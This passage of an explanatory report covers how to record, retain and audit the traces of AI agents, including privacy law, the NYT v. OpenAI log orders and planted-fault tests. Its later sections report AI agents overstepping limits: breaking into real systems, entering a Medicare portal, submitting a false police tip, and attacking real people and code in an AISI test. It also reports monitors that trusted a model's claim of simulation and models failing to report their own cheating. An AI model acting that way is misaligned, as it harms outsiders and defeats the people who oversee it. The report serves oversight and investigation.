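In the example above, that reduces six months of whole-context traces from 209 GB to 30 GB. A seven-day holding period adds 8 GB. The agents run no faster, because the software still has to record every run. The saving shrinks as conflicts become more common. If a quarter of runs involved a conflict, the software would keep 32.5% of the traces, or 68 GB.

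The holding period has to be long enough for conflicts to be discovered. Nobody would have noticed the faulty canary before the next release window, and both agents had reported success, so a rule that kept only failed runs would have deleted both traces. The remedy is a small, permanent index of every run, listing each read, search and write with the agent, the item, its version and the time. At 200 bytes a step, the index would take about 0.4 GB for the six months. Software can search it for conflicts as soon as a run ends, and again later if someone improves the detection rules.

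In this example, though, storing each block once makes sampling unnecessary. The full set of traces then takes 9.4 GB, much less than the 38 GB for a sample of traces that repeat blocks. Keeping everything also preserves the evidence for claims about every action, such as that every external email had approval, which can't be proved from a sample. Sampling still makes sense for large extras, such as screenshots.

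### What a trace contains

Privacy is a better reason than disk space to store less. Chen and colleagues showed that diagnosis depends on having the agents' inputs, but those inputs can contain almost anything. Suppose an agent manages Dana's inbox. Its context might include a customer's home address, a colleague's remark about an illness and a password in a forwarded message. The customer and the colleague never chose to deal with an agent and may not know it exists.

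The repetition that Yu and colleagues measured makes such text harder to remove. If the customer asks the company to delete her address, someone has to find every copy, which may include copies in checkpoints, debug logs and hidden folders as well as in the trace that the company knows about.

### The law on keeping and deleting logs

The EU AI Act requires companies to keep logs from high-risk systems, which include many systems for recruitment and credit scoring. Article 12 covers the automatic recording of these logs. Article 19 requires providers, the companies that develop the systems, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on deployers, the organizations that use the systems.

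None of these duties applies yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain all three articles.

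The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already limits the logging of personal data. An organization may collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. People can often demand erasure, but not, for instance, when another law requires the organization to keep the data or when it needs the data for a legal claim.

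The AI Act's six-month minimum is a reasonable starting point for retention schedules, and the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen calls it a "legal baseline". But Articles 19 and 26 both allow other laws, particularly data protection law, to set a different period. The articles also don't give a company permission to keep everything in a trace for six months.

Suppose a company uses an agent to screen job applications, and two months later a rejected applicant asks the company to delete her data. Once the Act's duties apply, the company would have a good reason to keep a log entry with the time, the agent's version and the decision. It would be harder to justify keeping 40 copies of her résumé, one in the logged input of each model call. But if the log contained only the decision, nobody could tell whether the agent had misread the résumé. Keeping a single encrypted copy, with a deletion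 date and a reference from each call, would make it possible to check this while storing less of her data.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

A court can override a company's short retention period for logs. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to train models. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights*, the order covered chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy laws entitled people to erase. MLex reported in *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) that the judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate share of the evidence of copyright infringement.

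OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) called the demand for indefinite retention an overreach that conflicted with OpenAI's promises to users. Within days, Judge Wang denied the company's request to reconsider the retention order, because she considered it too early to judge whether the order was proportionate. The order did not affect business customers with a zero-retention agreement, since OpenAI had never stored their prompts or the model's answers.

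On 9 October 2025, the court approved a deal between the two sides that ended the general order. OpenAI no longer had to preserve new chats, with effect from 26 September. It still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and it had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts. OpenAI said that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the stored data.

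A separate dispute concerned which logs the publishers could see. They asked for 120 million, and OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million. It later proposed to search that sample and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' works. On 5 January 2026, Judge Sidney Stein ruled that OpenAI had to produce the whole sample (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*). He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests but relied on three safeguards: the size of the sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting the use of the material. In March, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

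The dispute over deletion continued in July 2026, when the news organizations asked the court to punish OpenAI, accusing it of deleting chat logs and hiding its ability to search them (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI replied in August that it had not violated the preservation order or misrepresented what it could search (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). The main copyright claims were still awaiting a ruling in early November, and *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) describes the latest filings.

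The case concerned chats, but a court could make a similar order about agents' traces. A court can suspend deletion even if a company has promised to delete records after 30 days, but text that the company never stores can't become evidence. Maatman and his co-authors advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. Otherwise, a company may have to pause deletion for everyone and preserve far more than a case requires.

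Dai and colleagues compared a proxy's record with the model provider's stored copy of the same traffic, a check that works only while the provider keeps its copy. OpenAI says it normally removes the inputs and outputs of business customers' programs from its logs after 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them. An investigator who starts after that, or whose company has a zero-retention agreement, will probably have no provider's copy to compare.

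### Privacy methods compared

Suppose an agent sends Ana Costa's refund letter to another customer, Ana Castro. The following methods would each hide some of the customers' data but leave an investigator with very different evidence.

| Method | What an investigator can still do | What is no longer possible |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Follow the steps and see which agent took each one | Reading the removed values, or telling whether two of them matched |
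| Pseudonyms | Tell whether two steps concerned the same person | Naming the person without the lookup table |
| Hashes in place of content | Compare values, and check a copy that someone else supplies | Reading the content if no copy survives |
| Encryption with controlled access | Everything, once the key holder agrees | Investigating without permission |
| Deleting the keys | Show that an entry existed and where it came in the order | Reading the content, ever again |
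| Short retention | Everything until the deadline | Everything after it |
| Aggregate analysis | Find common faults and how often they occur | Attributing any single action |

If an agent sends a letter about one customer to another, redacting their names would hide the mistake. With both names replaced by `[CUSTOMER]`, the log shows a letter about `[CUSTOMER]` going to `[CUSTOMER]`, which looks correct. Automatic redaction also misses details that identify people indirectly, such as a remark about being the only dentist in a village. Because the stored input no longer matches what the model received, a replay may not reproduce the agent's behavior.

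Redaction is the right choice for passwords and API keys, which an investigator rarely needs to read. The software should remove them before it writes the record, because copies may remain in backups if it removes them later.

With pseudonyms, the log would show a letter about customer-17 going to customer-42, so the mistake would be obvious. The investigator could ask whoever holds the lookup table to identify and contact the two customers. The software has to use the same pseudonym for a person in every agent's trace, or nobody could follow that person's case from one agent to the next. But consistent pseudonyms let a reader collect every entry about one person, and a few details may be enough to guess who it is. Under the GDPR, pseudonymized data remains personal data for anyone who can connect it to a person.

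The same weakness affects the ChatGPT logs. *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*, a commentary on the order to produce them, criticizes the judge for treating anonymization as enough. The criticism is reasonable, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses in chats, and removing names and addresses leaves much of that in place. However, the court also restricted how the lawyers who read the logs could use them.

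Encryption with controlled access preserves the most evidence. The software encrypts the contents of each run with a separate key, and a service releases a key only for a stated reason and records who asked. In the refund case, an investigator could open that one run without seeing any other customer's letters. The protection depends on the rules for releasing keys. If every engineer can get any key without giving a reason, encryption still keeps out outside thieves, but it doesn't prevent employees from reading customer data out of curiosity.

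Deleting a key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including those in backups. Deleting a log entry would break the hash chain, but if the chain covers the encrypted text, the company can destroy the key instead and the chain will still verify. The index would show that an agent sent a letter at a certain time, but not what the letter said.

Deleting a key doesn't erase the data if an agent framework has kept an unencrypted copy, which is likely given how many places Yu and colleagues found such copies. Separate keys also limit the storage savings, because copies of a document encrypted with different keys no longer match, and the software can't recognize them as one block. All the savings in the storage estimate above came from repetition within a run, so using one key per run would preserve them. If a run contains two people's data, the company may need separate keys for separate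 blocks so that it can erase one person's data without losing the other's.

Short retention is the easiest method to run and explain, but it works better for problems that people notice quickly. If the release window for geo-canary came 40 days after the run, a 30-day limit would already have removed the evidence. The company can keep records longer for runs that involved a conflict or led to a complaint, and delete all others on schedule.

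Aggregate analysis lets a team learn from traces before deleting them. A program can count refused writes or dismissed notices, and a model can look for recurring faults across many runs. *Insights Generator* (2026) compares five systems that look for such faults. Their average cost per analysis ranged from about $5 to $44, and their average time from 15 to 48 minutes. The model still has to read the original text, so it needs the same access rules as any other reader. The results can also identify people when a group is small. For example, if an agent works only for Dana, a report that it mishandled 12 messages reveals a lot about her.

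These methods work best together. A company could keep the index of reads and writes for years under pseudonyms, keep the full contents encrypted for 90 days, and then delete the keys except for runs under investigation. Investigators could still use the index to see who acted and in what order, but they could no longer find out exactly what most agents had read, so they could not diagnose failures that surface late.

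### Why hashing a guessable value does not hide it

Nobody can calculate the original text from a hash, but anyone can hash a guess and compare the two hashes. If a log contains the hash of a medical test result that can only be "positive" or "negative", a reader needs at most two guesses to learn which it is.

Even billions of possible values offer little more protection. There are 10 billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, so a computer that calculates a billion hashes per second can try them all in ten seconds, and a single modern graphics card is faster. Names, birth dates, salaries and email addresses can be guessed the same way. A randomly generated 128-bit API key can't, because it has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. A company can therefore store the hash of such a key and later check whether a leaked key is the one an agent used.

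Programmers often add a salt, a random string that the software hashes together with the value. A salt stored in the log stops attackers from using ready-made tables of hashes, but they can still test guesses by hashing each one with the salt. If the software hashes the value with a secret key kept outside the log, only someone with the key can test guesses.

Storage systems that store identical blocks only once can leak information in the same way, since they usually identify a block by its hash. Yu and colleagues warn that plain hashes can reveal that two customers' traces contain the same text, and can let someone check whether the store contains a text they have guessed. They recommend separate stores for separate customers, and salted hashes where even a match between two texts is sensitive. They also note that deleting a reference to a shared block doesn't delete the block, so the software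 has to remove blocks that no trace uses anymore.

Guessing can help an investigator too. If the log of the canary case contained only a hash of the image name that B read, the investigator could hash the names of the faulty and the correct image and see which one matched. This would show which image B had read without anyone having stored the text. It works only when the investigator already knows the candidates, so a hash is a poor replacement for a long email or a web page that has since changed.

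### Surveillance and control of the logs

Even a secure log can harm people if authorized readers misuse it. A trace of an agent that works for Dana also records when she gave instructions, how long she took to approve a request and how often she changed her mind. Her manager could use it to rank her against her colleagues, although the company collected it to investigate faults. Workers who expect this may switch to agents on their private accounts, which would leave the company with no record.

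Users have similar worries about AI providers. In September 2026, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of chats without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, says in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data.

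Records of agents' actions can also protect the people those actions affect. If an agent makes a commit with an employee's settings or sends an email from her account, she may need the trace to prove that she didn't do it. Someone whom an agent refused a job or a refund may need the same kind of evidence to challenge the decision. Deleting all the records would protect these people's privacy, but they would then have to rely on the company's account of what happened.

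This is a good argument for recording what agents do, but a weaker one for recording everything people say to them. To show that an agent sent an email, Dana needs the agent's identity, the approval and the message, not a six-month history of her working hours. A company can keep the index for all runs, but keep the full text only for shared systems and actions with outside effects. It can also ban using traces to judge staff performance. Staff can trust the ban more easily if their representative can see who has opened the traces and why.

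A related objection is that logs give power to whoever holds them. The holder can search them, decide what to release and learn things about other people that those people can't learn about the holder. In the sanctions dispute, for example, the publishers' lawyer, Steven Lieberman, accused OpenAI of spending two years misrepresenting its ability to search its training data (Stanciuc, 2026, *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case*). OpenAI denies misleading anyone. Whoever is right, the publishers needed a court to find out what the company could search, and the users who wrote the chats were not parties to the case.

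Splitting control over the logs is a better response to this imbalance than keeping fewer of them, since a company that runs agents will usually know more about them than the people they affect, even with fewer logs. An outside auditor can hold the latest hash, so the company can't secretly rewrite the log. A second organization can hold half of a key, so that neither it nor the company can read the contents alone. Services can send receipts directly to the person an agent acts for, as *Notarized Agents* proposes, which gives that person evidence the company doesn't control. These arrangements make investigations slower, and they don't help if a court or government can order both organizations to cooperate. The contents most likely to cause harm, such as health details and private messages, are therefore safest if the software never records them, even though some failures will then remain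 unexplained.

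## Testing whether a system is inspectable

The most direct way to test whether a system is inspectable is to cause some failures on purpose and have an outsider try to work out from the records what the agents did. A company that logs every read, gives each agent its own credential and sends its latest hash to an auditor may still not know whether an outsider could do this.

### Planting the conflicts

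An outside reviewer could run the test as follows:

1. The company sets up a copy of its system with the same agents, software and logging settings, connected to test versions of its cluster, database and mail server. The reviewer adds a separate recorder that neither the agents nor the company can change.
2. The reviewer lists the conflicts and errors to plant, writes down the correct answers to the five questions for each, and keeps the list secret.
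3. The agents do several weeks of ordinary work. The reviewer plants the faults at times the company doesn't know and leaves most tasks alone.
4. The company's usual monitoring and its usual schedule for deleting records stay in force. The reviewer notes which planted conflicts the system reports, and when.
5. Investigators who have never seen the system receive only the records. The reviewer points them to each affected item and asks the five questions. They can't question the agents or the developers.
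6. The reviewer checks their answers against the list and the separate recorder.

To plant the canary conflict, the reviewer would put geo on the wrong image, assign the repair to A and the canary to B, and delay A's repair until B had read the image. Agents' timing varies, so without the delay B might read the repaired image and no conflict would occur. Even with the delay, the reviewer should count a planted conflict only after confirming with the recorder that it happened.

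The list should include conflicts such as an overwritten change, a stale read, an item that appears after another agent's search, and two incompatible answers that a summary combines into one. It should also include faults in the records, such as an email that the reviewer sends from an agent's account by a route the agents' software doesn't log. The reviewer shouldn't treat an agent's own assurance that all went well as evidence, since the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that models did not reliably report their own cheating when it asked them.

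### Five measures

The table defines the measures and gives invented results for one test with 60 planted conflicts.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Effects matched to a logged action | Changes in the reviewer's recorder that also appear in the agents' log, divided by all changes in the recorder | 1,960 of 2,000 (98%) |
| Effects matched to one agent | Changes for which the records identify a single agent, and the right one, divided by all changes in the recorder | 1,700 of 2,000 (85%) |
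| Planted conflicts reported | Conflicts the system reported, divided by conflicts that the recorder confirmed | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Accuracy of reconstruction | Correct answers to the five questions, divided by all questions asked | 251 of 300 (84%) |
| Time to detection | Time from each conflict to the first report of it | 30 within an hour, 54 within 30 days, 6 never |

Although the 40 unmatched effects are only 2% of the total, they may still matter. If all of them are emails sent by one script, the company has no log of that script's emails. The second measure has to check that the log names the right agent, because otherwise a log that attributed every action to the same wrong agent would score 100%.

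The reviewer should score each of the five questions separately. Suppose the investigators correctly identified who acted in 58 of the 60 cases, the authority in 55, the order in 50 and the effect in 57, but the information behind the action in only 31. The average score of 84% would not show that they could explain what the agent had relied on only about half the time. Investigators should also be allowed to answer that the records don't show something. If they gave that answer in 22 of the 29 cases where they failed to identify the information, the other 7 are more serious failures, because the investigators drew a wrong conclusion from the records.

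How well a case can be reconstructed also depends on the investigator. On the same traces, Chen and colleagues got relatively strong diagnoses from Claude 4.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, and weaker ones from Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. To separate the quality of the records from the skill of the investigators, the reviewer can give a second, similar group the same cases and records, plus everything from the separate recorder. If the second group does much better, the company's records are missing something, but if both do badly, the cases may be hard.

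The reviewer should state how many conflicts the system had reported after an hour, a day and a month, rather than an average time to detection, which would leave out the six conflicts that nobody found. The reviewer should also count false alarms, because a system that flagged every write would report all 60 conflicts but produce too many reports for anyone to read.

### What 60 conflicts can prove

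A result of 54 out of 60 is an estimate, because another 60 conflicts of the same kinds would give a somewhat different count. If p is the true share of such conflicts that the system reports, the ends of a 95% interval are the two values of p that satisfy

(0.9 − p)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / 60

The company can say that its system probably reports between about 80% and 95% of conflicts like these, so it may miss between one in twenty and one in five.

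A perfect score leaves doubt too. If the system really missed 5% of conflicts, the chance that it would still report all 60 is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or about one in 22. A perfect result therefore can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the reviewer would need about 300 conflicts and no misses.

These calculations assume that the conflicts are independent and resemble the ones the company cares about. Suppose the 60 conflicts include ten of each of six kinds, and all six misses are of one kind, items that appeared after a search. The system then reports 100% of five kinds and 40% of the sixth, so the overall rate of 90% isn't accurate for any kind. Ten out of ten is also weak evidence that the system reliably reports a single kind, because a system that missed a quarter of such conflicts would get that score about 6% of the time.

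### Why a good score can mislead

The results on AFTraj suggested that planted faults can be easier to spot than natural ones, so the mix of the two can determine which method looks best. Xu and Gao compared six methods on that benchmark, where planted failures made up 66% of the test. The most accurate method would have lost first place if that share had been below 63%.

The reviewer can partly correct for this by using the separate recorder to look for conflicts that arose on their own during the weeks of work, and scoring those separately. Nobody designed these conflicts to be found, though there will be fewer of them and the reviewer will miss some.

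A company can also tune its system to the test. If it knows that the reviewer often uses the canary case, it can add a rule that compares every canary with its live service. The score would rise even though the system records no additional reads. Ye and Lin's rules for datasheet agents caught all 50 planted faults for much the same reason. The reviewer should replace some of the conflicts for each test and report the results for the new kinds separately.

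Testers can plant only the problems they think of. In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during security exercises. Its pre-release tests had never included an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet. Anthropic has since added one, which will help with that situation but may not help with others that testers haven't anticipated.

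A complete log is also of little use if nobody reads it. One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't find it until August. A first scan, in July, covered about 141,000 transcripts of exercises in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It missed another set of transcripts from exercises with internet access, which Anthropic noticed only while collecting transcripts for METR, the independent evaluator. A test for this problem has to measure how long detection takes under ordinary monitoring. Accuracy in a planted-fault test isn't enough, because the investigators know there is something to find and where to look.

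Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. But four incidents are too few to measure how much the search misses. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Three of the four had also already turned up in an automated search, so they may have been easy to find. A reviewer could get a much better estimate by hiding a few hundred invented incidents in the archive.

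An agent's justifications can also mislead automated monitors. When Anthropic ran its new monitors on the transcripts, those that read the model's reasoning missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, a model with restricted access. The model had written in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, and the monitors accepted this as true.

### How long discovery took in 2026

Real inquiries are a check on planted tests, but they cover only incidents that somebody eventually found. The table shows the time from each event to its discovery by the organization that ran the agent.

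| Incident | Date | Discovery | Delay | Outside organization informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude breaks into real systems during an exercise | January | August | About 7 months | By 9 September |
| OpenAI agent enters a Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days | 10 September |
| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 7 October |
| Agents act against outsiders in an AISI test | 25–28 July | 28 July | Up to 3 days | By 4 August |

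In the first three cases, the organization found the incident by reviewing stored records. AISI found its incident quickly because a security alert went off while the test was still running.

### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting around restrictions on data. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it filled in the tip form with a sighting it had made up.

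An investigator could answer most questions from the transcript. It identified the model and contained its instructions, which barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the instructions did not rule out submitting forms, so no specific rule prohibited the tip, though nobody had authorized it.

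*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, and that the police found it only after Anthropic told them about it. The tip seemed to come from a person who might have information about the case, but the name and contact fields were blank, so the police record did not identify the sender. In a planted test, this tip would count as matched to one agent because Anthropic had the transcript, although the people it affected could not trace it to that agent.

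The transcript was less informative about why Claude sent the tip. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* reports that Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and wasn't trying to deceive anyone, but that further analysis may change its view. Outsiders can't check most of the other cases in the report because Anthropic withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request.

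The order of the review may explain some of the 72-day delay. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* reports that Anthropic began in July with security exercises that were supposed to have no internet access, and only later reviewed tests that used live websites. Starting with the more dangerous exercises was reasonable, but it delayed the review of the tests in which an agent was most likely to affect an outsider. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

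### The Medicare portal

In June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medical care when it got past restrictions on a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses emails and text messages that the government released in November to reconstruct what followed.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at least 29 days later. The email went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, so its figure is a day longer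 than the dates in the table imply.

At least a third of the delay before the email therefore came after OpenAI knew. A planted-fault test that stops timing when the company finds the fault would not measure this part. A fuller test would have the company notify the owner of the affected system and stop timing when someone there could act on the message.

OpenAI's records showed that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. On 18 September, Services Australia was still checking its own logs to make sure that the agent had done nothing beyond what OpenAI described. This was the right check, because the agency had no other way to verify OpenAI's account. But a lack of evidence in a server's log is reassuring only if the server would have logged such access.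 The data the agent had written to an internal server was still under investigation when the government announced the breach.

The agency's own systems had not raised an alarm. The investigation would also examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Without OpenAI's retrospective review, the agency might never have known to look.

### AISI's replay

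In July, AISI tested seven models on simulated networks, with internet access on and the developers' safeguards against misuse off. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then reviewed all 122 with automated scans and expert reading. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 runs. Nine of those runs used Mythos 5, and in the most serious one, the agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

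The alert came from general network monitoring. AISI was not monitoring the evaluation itself in real time. Such monitoring could have flagged the behavior sooner, and AISI is now adding it. AISI has also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Some of the evidence would have been hard to interpret from one run alone. An agent left accounts and instructions in public, and agents in later runs found and used them. The outside platform's log would show the same account for several agents, and a later agent's trace would not show which agent had created it. AISI could connect the runs because it had every run's transcript.

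According to Obsolete's *The British Government's AI Security Institute Also Lost Control*, the saved summary of Mythos 5's reasoning contains a refusal at one point in the attack, apparently because the model writing the summaries declined to describe what it had read. An investigator who had only the summaries would have been missing the reasoning at a point where it mattered.

In August, AISI couldn't tell when the agent had understood that its targets were real. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published on 23 October, used replay to examine this. The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. In some versions, they edited the summary to state clearly that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. The edits did not lower the rate of attacks,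 according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, and the model often agreed that an attack would be harmful and then carried it out. When its reasoning about the target was wrong, it always took a real target for a simulated one, which suggests a bias rather than random confusion.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the same day. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that in replays from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The original attack was therefore typical of this model at that point, which a single transcript could not have established.

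Replay can't show what the model believed in July, and a replay that starts from a summary is less exact than one that starts from the original context. Anthropic's July report on the earlier incidents said that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. In September, after running replays and studying the model's internals, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own statements.

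### Checklist

The items below run from the bare fact that something happened to its cause. A failure near the top weakens the answers further down.

| What an investigator can establish | What to check |
|---|---|
| That an action took place | A record that the agents can't change matches their log in both directions |
| Which agent took it | Every running copy of an agent has its own credential, and outside systems log it |
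| What it was based on | The trace contains the full input to each model call, with the version of every item read and the condition of every search |
| Who authorized it | A server outside the agent's control logs the approval, the person and each agent in between |
| What came first | Shared items have version numbers, so the order doesn't depend on clocks |
| What effect it had | The affected system's own log is available for as long as the agents' traces |
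| Whether another agent disagreed | The system keeps losing changes and first answers, with the rule or person that decided |
| Whether the records have changed | Someone outside the company holds recent hashes and entry numbers |
| What caused a failure | The team can restore the run at any step and repeat it safely |
| All of this in time to act | Someone reads the records on a schedule, tests that reading with planted faults, and knows whom to notify |
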